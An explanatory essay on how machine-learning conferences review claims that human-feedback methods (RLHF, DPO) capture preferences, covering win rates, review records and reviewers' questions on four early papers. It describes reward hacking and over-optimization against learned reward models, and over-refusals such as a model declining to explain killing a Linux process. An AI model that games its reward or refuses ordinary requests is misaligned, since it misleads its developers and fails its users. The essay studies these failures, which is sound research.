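# What Counts as Evidence When Conferences Review Claims About Human-Feedback Methods

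## How conference review works and what human-feedback methods claim

A human-feedback method trains an AI model from people's judgments of its outputs. Developers of language models use such methods to steer a model toward answers that people find helpful and safe. Many papers about these methods go to three large machine-learning conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). In a typical paper, the authors claim that a new method captures human preferences better than an older one. Other researchers review the paper, the authors get a week or two to reply, and the conference accepts or rejects it.

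### From comparisons to a trained model

Human-feedback methods usually rely on paired comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. This is often easier than writing a good answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons between short stretches of behavior to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots, and needed human feedback on only about 0.1% of the agents' interactions. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the same approach to summaries of Reddit posts. It used people's comparisons between summaries to train a model to predict which summary people would prefer, then trained a summarizer to score well on those predictions. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the model that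 predicts people's choices is called the reward model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard mathematics. Developers begin by fine-tuning a language model on good examples of the task. This is the starting model, and it produces the pairs of answers that people compare. To turn people's picks into numbers, the developers then need an assumption about how people choose, and the popular one is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

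$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. A reward score therefore means little on its own.

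The formula assumes a lot about people's preferences. Because each answer gets a single number, the model implies that if people usually pick A over B and B over C, they usually pick A over C. A single reward function also represents all the labelers, however much they disagreed.

The reward model itself is often a copy of the starting model with an extra layer that outputs one number. For each labeled pair, with $y_w$ the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they passed over, the training loss is

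$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 when the chosen answer is 2 points below. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset. The trained model predicts the choices that these labelers made, on these prompts, between answers from this starting model.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, which researchers at this stage call the policy and write as $\pi$, to earn high reward without moving too far from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

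$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's distribution of answers differs from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was fitted to. Far from that text, a policy can find answers that score well but that people would dislike. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. The problem also arises in practice. A reviewer quoted on NeurIPS's review page for *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) highlighted the figure in which performance starts to fall as the summarizer moves too far from its starting point.

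Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is Rafailov and colleagues' way of skipping the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: take the starting model, multiply the probability of each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, that solution expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between two answers to the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. Call the part that remains $s(x,y)$. The developers can then fit the policy directly to the labeled pairs, using the reward model's loss with $s$ in place of $r$:

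$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each DPO training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with most weight on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO uses no reinforcement learning and doesn't need to generate new answers during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF on summarization and single-turn dialogue. DPO is much simpler to run, but it relies on the same human comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so it adds no new information about what people want.

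### Win rate

Papers usually report a win rate as evidence that people like a method's output, because a low loss or a high reward doesn't show this. The win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which judges prefer one method's output to another's. The judges may be people or another language model.

Suppose a new method and an old one each answer the same 200 prompts. Judges prefer the new method's answer on 104 prompts, prefer the old one's on 72, and call 24 a tie. If ties count against the new method, its win rate is 104 out of 200, or 52%. If the authors drop the ties, it is 104 out of 176, or 59%. If each tie counts as half a win, it is 58%. The same judgments can therefore look like a near draw or a clear lead, depending on how ties are counted.

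A win rate also depends on the opponent and the prompts. Stiennon and colleagues' models clearly beat the human-written reference summaries on Reddit posts, but on news articles, with no further training, the same models did slightly worse than the human references. The claim "people prefer our summaries to human ones" would therefore be fair only for the Reddit posts.

### One review cycle

At ICML 2026, the review process took about three months from submission to decision. Papers were due on January 28 and reviews on March 12. Authors and reviewers had from March 24 to April 7 for replies and discussion, area chairs had until April 13 to write recommendations, and authors heard the outcome on April 30.

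Authors submit their papers anonymously, and the reviewers are anonymous too. The main text can be up to eight pages at ICML and nine at NeurIPS and ICLR. The appendix can be any length, but reviewers don't have to read it. This is a limitation for claims about preferences, since details such as who the raters were and what instructions they got tend to go in the appendix.

Several reviewers then assess the paper separately. ICML aims for three reviews per paper. ICLR papers usually get three to five, and Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, found that about two thirds of papers in 2024 and 2025 had four. Each reviewer describes strengths and weaknesses, asks questions, scores qualities such as soundness and presentation, and gives an overall score. The same overall score can mean different things at different conferences.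 NeurIPS and ICML use a scale from 1 to 6, so 6 is the highest score. ICLR used 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 in 2024 and 2025, where 6 was borderline.

ICML expects reviewers to have at least the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two published papers as a main author, and to take on five or six submissions. ICML 2026 had over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, according to Dudík (2026), *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. ICML instructs reviewers to check whether the experiments test the paper's hypotheses and whether the claims follow from the results. Reviewers are not expected to repeat the experiments. Dudík also studied an experiment that randomly assigned reviewers to either a ban on language models or a policy allowing limited use. Among survey respondents under the ban, 22.5% admitted using one anyway. The choice of policy made almost no difference to scores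 or decisions.

The authors then reply to the reviews in a rebuttal, usually followed by some discussion. Reviewers can change their scores at this point, and authors can often present new results, though the rules vary by conference. NeurIPS has added a step before the rebuttal. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection, writes a first assessment and lists what the authors would need to address to change the outcome. If that list includes a missing human study, the authors have a strong reason to produce one quickly.

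After that, the reviewers and area chair discuss the paper without the authors. The area chair then writes a meta-review, which gives a final assessment and a recommendation. Senior area chairs compare recommendations across papers, and the program chairs, who run the whole process, take part in the final decisions. Scores matter a lot but don't determine the decision. At NeurIPS, an area chair can go against unanimous reviewers, but is then expected under the handbook to write a justification as thorough as a full review.

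ICLR (2026) reports accepting 5,355 of that year's 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. Thousands of authors withdrew their papers before a decision, and the acceptance rate among the 13,763 papers that received one was 39%.

### What the public can read afterwards

All three conferences run their reviewing on the website OpenReview. A paper's open review record consists of any reviews, replies, score updates and decision that the conference makes public there or in its proceedings. How much is public depends on the conference and on whether the paper was accepted.

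| | During review | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | Papers, reviews and replies are public | All of this stays public | All of this stays public, with the authors' names |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Nothing is public | Reviews, meta-reviews and discussion with the authors | Public only if the authors opt in |
| ICML 2026 | Nothing is public | Reviews, meta-reviews, discussion with the authors, and the paper as first submitted | Public only if the authors opt in |

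Of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, ICLR is the most useful for studying what evidence persuades reviewers, because it shows rejected papers as well as accepted ones. It also keeps withdrawn papers on the site. ICML only began publishing reviews in 2025. At NeurIPS and ICML, readers mostly see accepted papers, so they can't tell whether the rejected ones had the same kind of evidence.

For earlier years, the NeurIPS proceedings have their own review pages, which are patchy. The page for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) has three reviews but no scores, author reply or meta-review. The 2020 page for Stiennon and colleagues' paper has four reviews and also lacks a field for scores. Readers can tell that scores changed only because two reviewers mentioned it in their text, one going from 6 to 7 and the other from 2 to 6.

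OpenReview displays only the final version of each review, so when a reviewer raises a score, the new number replaces the old one. First-round scores survive only where someone saved them in time. The main source is Paper Copilot, which Yang, Wei and Pei (*Paper Copilot*, 2026) describe as the only public archive of its kind they know of. Its software collects timestamped snapshots of ICLR reviews throughout the discussion period, so readers can compare each reviewer's score before and after the rebuttal. For conferences that don't disclose such revisions, Yang and colleagues ask authors to submit their scores voluntarily, which is much less reliable because the authors who respond may not be typical. Kargaran and colleagues used saved scores from ICLR 2024 and 2025 for their study of rebuttals, though technical problems left under 5% of papers without first-round scores. The two projects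 share an author as well as data, so they shouldn't count as independent checks on each other.

Overwriting can mislead readers. Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, points out that a reviewer may raise a score after the rebuttal without editing the review's text. The page then shows an objection from before the rebuttal beside a score from after it. A review that complains of a missing human evaluation but gives a high score may look careless, even though the authors supplied the evaluation and the reviewer just never edited the complaint.

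It is less clear whether earlier versions of the papers themselves remain available. Kargaran and colleagues write that old PDFs of ICLR submissions are still public, while Lu warns that first drafts from the same years may be overwritten and missing from the revision history. ICLR promises in its 2027 guidelines to keep links to the submitted versions, which is consistent with Kargaran and colleagues' account, but the history of the particular paper is still worth checking.

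The scores shown for ICLR 2026, unlike those for other years, are first-round scores. In November 2025, during the discussion period, someone exploited a bug in OpenReview to collect the names of authors and reviewers for about 10,000 papers, and reports of harassment, bribery and collusion followed. ICLR froze the discussion, restored reviews and scores to their pre-discussion state, and gave every paper a new area chair. Readers who want to see the effect of a rebuttal that year therefore have to rely on the comments and the meta-review.

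All three conferences keep the discussion between reviewers and the area chair private. An argument made there can determine whether a borderline paper is accepted, and the meta-review may be the only public record of that argument.

Acceptance depends on more than the evidence. ICLR's organizers, explaining their policies for 2027, write that reviewers judge both whether convincing evidence accompanies a paper's main claims and whether its findings are new and important. They add that review signals credibility to people outside the field, who may rely on it to make policy or business decisions. Those people can't tell from an acceptance how much of the decision rests on the evidence. In NeurIPS's meta-review of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), for instance, the area chair weighed a lack of technical novelty against strong results and a dataset that others would find useful,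 and recommended acceptance. Someone who wants to know whether a method captures human preferences better therefore has to find out which evidence led reviewers to accept that claim and whether that evidence is good enough.

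## What "better captures human preferences" can mean, and the evidence each meaning needs

Authors who write that a method "better captures human preferences" could mean any of five things, and each needs different evidence.

| What the authors may mean | What they would measure |
|---|---|
| The reward model predicts people's choices better | Accuracy on labeled pairs kept out of training |
| The trained model earns more learned reward | Average reward-model score of its answers to new prompts |
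| An LLM judge picks its answers more often | Win rate, with a language model choosing |
| People pick its answers more often | Win rate, with people choosing |
| The model serves its users better | What happens to users, such as whether they finish their task and whether the answers turn out to be true |

An LLM judge is a language model that picks the better of two answers instead of a person. For DPO, which has no separate reward model, the score $s(x,y)$ is used in place of a reward model in the first two rows. Evidence for one row doesn't establish the row below it.

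### Predicting people's choices

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, meaning the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer a person chose. Guessing would get 50%. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the usual maximum at 60–75%. Accuracy in that range can be close to the rate at which people agree with each other. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on news summaries, it matched labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, while labelers matched each other's 66.9% of the time.

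An accurate reward model can still be a poor one to train with. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also needs clear gaps in score between the answers that the language model is likely to write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that when those answers all score about the same, training is slow however accurate the reward model is. One of its experiments used a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for human preferences, then squeezed its scores together without changing their order. The squeezed version ranked every pair correctly, yet a language model trained with it gained reward more slowly than with ordinary reward models, none of which ranked more than 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly. Razin and colleagues built the squeezed version to illustrate this, and they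 note that accuracy does help prevent reward hacking.

Ordinary reward models have a milder version of the problem. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scores reward models mainly on picking the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, this score correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model selects one. The score was a much weaker predictor of results from reinforcement learning. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good trained models, and results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different starting points.

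Malik and colleagues measured success with standard benchmarks, such as math problems. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured it with human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained language models with different reward models and put them on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce language models that did worse in the votes.

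### More reward, worse answers

A rise in learned reward during training mostly shows that the optimizer works, because training directly optimizes that reward. Learned reward is also an unreliable basis for comparing methods, because reward models can systematically overrate particular language models, as *CHARM* (2025) found. A different reward model may even score the same responses the opposite way. In experiments from *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), models trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals high, and one not used in training scored them low.

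These refusals are a case of reward hacking. Researchers call training over-optimization when it goes so far that it does more harm than good. At first, most of the gain in reward reflects real improvement, but eventually most of it can come from the reward model's errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

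Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the RLHF objective.) Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more labels both helped.

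Random errors alone wouldn't make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true reward on average, so more optimization doesn't make the answers worse. A fall requires a different kind of error, and systematic bias is an obvious candidate. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, for example, was biased toward long summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

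Since Gao and colleagues' gold judge was a model, their experiment shows only that one model's score can rise while another's falls. Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same fall with human judges, in the figure that their NeurIPS reviewer highlighted. They trained summarizers to varying degrees against an early reward model and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Labelers preferred the summaries more often after light training, but after the heaviest training, the reward model's predictions tended to be the opposite of the labelers' choices.

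In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that DPO has the same problem. With GPT-4 as the judge, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fit DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the problem. Coste, Anwar and colleagues showed in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that combining several reward models helps. Retraining the reward model on fresh human labels also helps, though each round helps less than the one before, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

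More labels also help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that with $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Raising $K$ much above $\log M$ therefore brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. The datasets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase that raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. This study too used a large reward model in place of people.

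An imperfect reward model doesn't have to cause such a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount. It ranks answers perfectly, so selecting by its scores does no harm. Problems arise when the errors favor something that training can produce more of, such as length or needless refusals. A gain in learned reward alone doesn't rule this out.

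### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra see over-optimization as part of a wider problem they call objective mismatch. In RLHF, developers judge the reward model by its accuracy, the language model during training by its reward, and the finished model perhaps by a benchmark score or a win rate. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that these numbers rise together, though developers tend to assume they do. The people who label the training pairs aren't the eventual users, and their prompts may not resemble what users ask. Each part can therefore look fine while the finished model behaves badly. In Lambert and Calandra's example, a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

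This matters because the usual remedies for over-optimization don't fix it. Stopping training early limits how far a model can exploit a reward model's errors, but it doesn't correct labels from the wrong people or prompts. *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper that argues mainly from examples and earlier research, but later experiments support it. Malik and colleagues, and separately Razin and colleagues, found that the best reward model to train with depends on the language model being trained, so a good accuracy figure from one setup may not carry over to another.

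### From an LLM judge to human raters

An LLM judge's win rate at least measures the finished model's answers, and the judge usually plays no part in training. But the win rate is evidence about people only to the extent that the judge agrees with them. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4's agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A newer model, GPT-5.5, reached 0.59, while human experts reached 0.72 with one another.

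A judge can disagree with people on many pairs and still rank two methods correctly, provided its mistakes don't favor either method, so both the pairs and the ranking are worth checking. *DSArena* (2026), which compares AI systems on data analysis, checks both. It has three LLM judges vote, under the same blind format, on 500 pairs that people have also voted on, then compares the individual votes and the overall rankings they produce.

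### What raters miss

People preferring a method's answers in a blind comparison is the most direct evidence that the method captures preferences, but raters may like an answer that serves users badly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied what raters' judgments leave out. They recruited two groups of native English speakers through Prolific. One group rated 900 texts for overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important, and the other checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less.

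Hosking and colleagues then tested whether tone affects which errors people notice. They gave language models hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, or in simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 more outputs. Raters again looked for errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The authors carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves, to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of outputs marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

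| Instruction to the model | Raters | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The raters' order is the reverse of the authors'. Raters found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found the most. The 300 outputs were spread over five styles, so each of the authors' figures comes from only about 60 outputs, too few to be confident that assertive answers contain more errors than cautious ones. The authors also knew what they were studying, and cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be explained by chance. Carelessness doesn't explain it well either, because in the first experiment raters marked down answers that belonged to a different prompt over 97% of the time.

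Ratings of assertiveness and quality were also correlated, at 0.68. Some of this may be because better answers sound more confident. But a method could still raise its human win rate partly by making a model's answers more assertive, and training on people's choices may encourage this. To show that users are better off, authors would need to check the facts in the answers or track what users accomplish with them.

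### The case for win rate

Some researchers think win rate should be the central measure anyway. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, make the most careful argument for this. They propose two conditions for any evaluation based on paired comparisons. First, when there is only one prompt and one answer from each side, the score should go up with the probability that people prefer the new answer. Second, prompts and answers should count in proportion to how often they occur. They prove that the only evaluations that meet both conditions have the form

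$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the new model's answer, $y_0$ is the opponent's answer, and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

This result shows why some popular alternatives to win rate are flawed. Reward-model accuracy is usually measured on a fixed set of answers that the new model might never write. The DPO loss has the same flaw, so it can improve while the win rate gets worse. Average learned reward is equivalent to one version of win rate only if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds and the reward model is right.

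I find the argument convincing as a reason to prefer win rate to those measures, but it leaves several things open.

The choice of $h$, the function applied to each prompt's win probability before averaging, can change which method scores higher. Suppose people prefer method A's answer to the opponent's 60% of the time on every prompt. They prefer method B's answer 95% of the time on half the prompts and 20% of the time on the rest. A has the higher ordinary win rate, 60% against 57.5%. But if $h$ is the log-odds, the version RLHF optimizes under Bradley-Terry, B scores higher, at 0.78 against 0.41. Both scores meet Zhang and Ranganath's conditions.

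The choice of opponent also matters, because a method can do best against one and badly against another if people's choices don't fit Bradley-Terry. The second condition requires plain averaging, which someone worried about rare disasters has good reason to reject. If a model gives one dangerous answer in every thousand, losing the comparison on that answer lowers its ordinary win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

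The deepest objection is that the choices themselves may not reflect what raters care about. The theorem takes the choices as given, but Hosking and colleagues' raters overlooked errors that they would presumably have cared about. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that people asked to choose may produce "non-attitudes", answers that don't reflect any real opinion. If so, an LLM judge that agrees closely with those answers has only learned to reproduce noise. A win rate is good evidence of what these raters chose, but showing that they chose well requires further evidence.

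### Writing a claim that others can check

Because a win rate depends on so much, authors need to fix at least these things for a claim to be checkable:

- Which people made the choices, how the authors recruited them, and what instructions they got. Crowdworkers, experts and a product's own users may prefer different answers.
- Which prompts they saw, where the prompts came from, and whether any were in the training data.
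- How the comparison worked. This includes the opponent, whether raters knew which model wrote which answer, and how the authors counted ties.
- How much tuning each method got. Zhang and Ranganath found that how well the optimization went predicted performance better than which objective the authors chose. If the authors try thirty settings for their own method and one for the baseline, the comparison may show only who tuned more.
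- Whether the models' answers were equally long, and how far each model had drifted from the starting model. Controlling for length lowered Stiennon and colleagues' win rates by about 5 percentage points, though people still preferred their larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

Drift from the starting model is hard to equalize across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two. Reporting each method's win rate at several amounts of drift is safer than choosing one amount and treating that comparison as fair.

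A vague abstract might say: "Our method captures human preferences better than DPO." Here is a checkable version, with invented numbers:

> We trained two models from the same starting model on the same 60,000 labeled pairs, one with our method and one with DPO. We tried 20 settings for each method and chose among them in the same way, using separate prompts. We then recruited 1,000 English-speaking adults through Prolific. Each saw one new prompt, drawn at random from a public set of chatbot conversations, and picked the better of the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. We did not allow ties. They picked our model's answer 56% of the time (95% confidence interval: 53–59%). Our model's answers averaged 212 words and the DPO model's 208. We report both models' KL divergence from the starting model, and win rates at two other training strengths.

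This claim is less exciting than the original, but it is clearly about what raters chose. A skeptic could repeat the comparison with experts instead of crowdworkers, or check the facts in those 560 winning answers.

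## What reviewers asked for in the open records

The open review records of four papers from 2017 to 2020 show what reviewers wanted to know when human-feedback methods were still fairly new. Two papers describe training agents to play Atari games, one describes training a language model to summarize text, and one proves theorems about learning from comparisons. All four appeared at NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), and they received 14 reviews in total.

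### Learned rewards and real scores

Games have a score, so Christiano and colleagues could check their 2017 method in a way that isn't possible for chatbots. They hid the score from the agent during training and then counted the points it earned. In some experiments they replaced the human labelers with a synthetic oracle, a program that looked up the score and picked the clip of play with more points.

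NIPS published three reviews of the paper. Reviewer 2 called the method a trivial extension of earlier work and asked for nothing. Reviewer 3 also thought it too close to earlier work, and was less enthusiastic if the main advance was just adding neural networks and harder tasks. Reviewer 3's more interesting concern was that agents trained on the oracle's comparisons sometimes beat agents trained on the score itself. A comparison reveals only which clip earned more points, so Reviewer 3 expected agents trained on comparisons to do strictly worse. The authors had suggested that the learned reward was smoother than the real score, but Reviewer 3 found this unsatisfying and wanted a more rigorous analysis.

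Reviewer 1, who recommended acceptance, asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one and suggested an explanation for the same puzzle. People may judge a clip by how promising the agent's position looks as well as by the points it has scored. A reward fitted to their choices would then give the agent credit for getting into good positions, which makes learning easier. This is plausible for human labelers but doesn't fit the oracle, which counted only points. Something like the paper's explanation works better there. Each label covers a whole clip, so the reward model has to divide the credit among the clip's moments. If it gives some to the moments just before a point, the agent gets useful guidance earlier.

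Whichever explanation is right, an agent can do better because its reward is easier to learn from, even if that reward is no more accurate. Conversely, Razin and colleagues' squeezed reward model is accurate but slow to learn from. A high game score therefore doesn't answer Reviewer 1's question about accuracy. None of the three reviewers asked how many people supplied labels, how often they agreed, or how uncertain the results were.

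The question of accuracy came up again a year later, when NIPS (2018) published three reviews of *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, which first trained agents on recordings of human play and then improved them with comparisons. Reviewer 1 pointed to a graph in which the learned reward and the game's score diverged. An agent could then earn a high learned reward for senseless play, so the reviewer asked whether its real score at the end of training was still acceptable. This is reward hacking, and it was easy to see only because the learned reward could be compared with the game's score.

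### When a program answers for people

The other two reviewers of the 2018 paper were more concerned about the oracle, the program that supplied the comparisons in most of the experiments. Reviewer 3 wasn't sure that it reasonably approximated a person. A program can tell 2,000 points from 2,003, but a person watching two clips probably can't. The reviewer asked whether differences this small were common, or whether anyone could usually see how the clips differed.

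Reviewer 2 noted that agents trained on human feedback nearly always did worse than those trained on the oracle's feedback. The reviewer suggested that these people might have lacked experience, or that people in general might be bad at giving this kind of feedback, which would make the method much less useful than it looked. Reviewer 2 also thought the comparison with other methods might be unfair. The authors presented their method as a way to learn without a score, but an oracle that reads the score could simply help the agent reconstruct it. In that case, the right comparison would be with an agent that learns from human demonstrations and also sees the real score. Finally, the reviewer proposed an experiment in which real annotators would spend their time either on extra demonstrations or on comparisons, to see which helped more.

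Reviewer 2 stayed at "weak accept" after the rebuttal. Reviewer 3 still called the reliance on an oracle a strong assumption, but raised the score because the work was interesting anyway and its scholarship and writing deserved more weight. This explanation shows that the authors had not settled the question about real people, which would not be clear from the higher score alone.

The same issue arose in the reviews NeurIPS posted for a more theoretical paper. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) proves how many comparisons and how much exploration an algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy. It also reports small tests with simulated answers, on a 4-by-4 grid and on random problems five steps long.

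Reviewer 1 asked for different evidence depending on what the authors wanted to claim. If the algorithm was the main contribution, the reviewer wanted it tested on more than toy problems, ideally with real people. If the main contribution was the mathematical analysis, the authors could keep the small experiments but give them less prominence. This seems right to me for human-feedback papers generally, since a paper needs human raters to show that people will like the results but not to prove something about simulated choices.

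Three of the four reviewers thought the paper's assumptions might be too strong. The main one, as Reviewer 1 described it, is that the probability of a person preferring one attempt at a task to another rises linearly with the gap in total reward. The reviewer wrote that real people clearly don't behave this way, as decades of behavioral economics have shown. The authors could strengthen the analysis by covering a family of choice models, including Bradley-Terry, and working out how far the guarantees degrade when the assumption fails. Reviewer 4 raised the more practical objection that people who write reward functions often don't know what total reward a policy will earn, which is why they have to keep adjusting the functions.

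One of the paper's results is a problem for win rates too. The authors showed that there may be no winning policy even if people compare individual attempts perfectly. Reviewer 3 suggested nontransitive dice as a reference for unfamiliar readers, and they make a good example. Suppose three policies each earn one of three scores, with equal probability:

| Policy | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
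| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

A labeler compares one attempt from each of two policies and picks the one with the higher score. A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. Each policy therefore wins about 56% of its comparisons with the next, although all three are equally good on average and the labeler never makes a mistake.

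The area chair raised a closely related objection in the NeurIPS meta-review. People can easily compare two attempts, but the area chair thought researchers should use the answers as clues about the reward function and then work out which policy is best, rather than treat each answer as a vote between the policies that produced the attempts. The area chair still recommended acceptance, leaving other researchers to judge the assumptions, but didn't believe the paper made these methods more practical yet.

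### A paper with human judges

In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people judged the finished summaries, so reviewers already had human evidence to assess. NeurIPS published four reviews, which initially differed a lot. It also published the authors' reply, in which they answered each objection and announced no new experiments.

Reviewer 1 had two major concerns. The first was that the paper had very little novelty, because an earlier paper by Ziegler and colleagues had already used the main techniques. The second was that the authors hadn't tested their claim that ROUGE is a poor guide to what people like. ROUGE is an automatic metric that scores a summary by how much of its wording overlaps with a human-written reference. If training a model to get high ROUGE scores worked just as well, there would be no point in collecting human feedback. The model also did well on both ROUGE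 and human ratings, which the reviewer took as a sign that the two are correlated.

The authors replied that the test was already in the appendix. Optimizing for ROUGE gave significantly worse results than optimizing for their reward model, and over-optimization set in early. They also explained why a model can do well on both measures without the two being closely linked. People tended to prefer summaries with higher ROUGE scores when the summaries came from the supervised baselines, but there was no correlation among summaries from the authors' best model. ROUGE could therefore help to sort weaker summaries but not to choose between good ones.

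Reviewer 1 raised the score from 6 to 7 because the authors had addressed one of the major concerns. The reviewer didn't name the concern, but it was almost certainly ROUGE, since the authors agreed with the reviewer about novelty. So the extra point probably came from evidence that the authors had submitted at the start, in an appendix that Reviewer 1 counted at 27 pages.

The authors left some of Reviewer 1's other questions unanswered. The reviewer asked whether they had tested their claim that collecting human feedback in large batches is better than collecting it continuously during training, and their reply describes no test. On news articles, by the reviewer's reading, a baseline called lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the article, had scored 0.5 to 1 point higher than the authors' model on a 7-point scale. The reviewer asked whether this meant that the model was bad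 at news or that something was wrong with the dataset. The authors instead discussed why lead-3 had outscored the human-written references. They called this result surprising, said it deserved more attention and pointed to an appendix.

This gap is bigger than it may seem, because matching the reference summaries is not much of an achievement if people rate the first three sentences of an article above them. The reply also describes the result more favorably than the final paper does. It says the model "matches" the references on news, while the abstract published by NeurIPS describes its summaries as "nearly as good".

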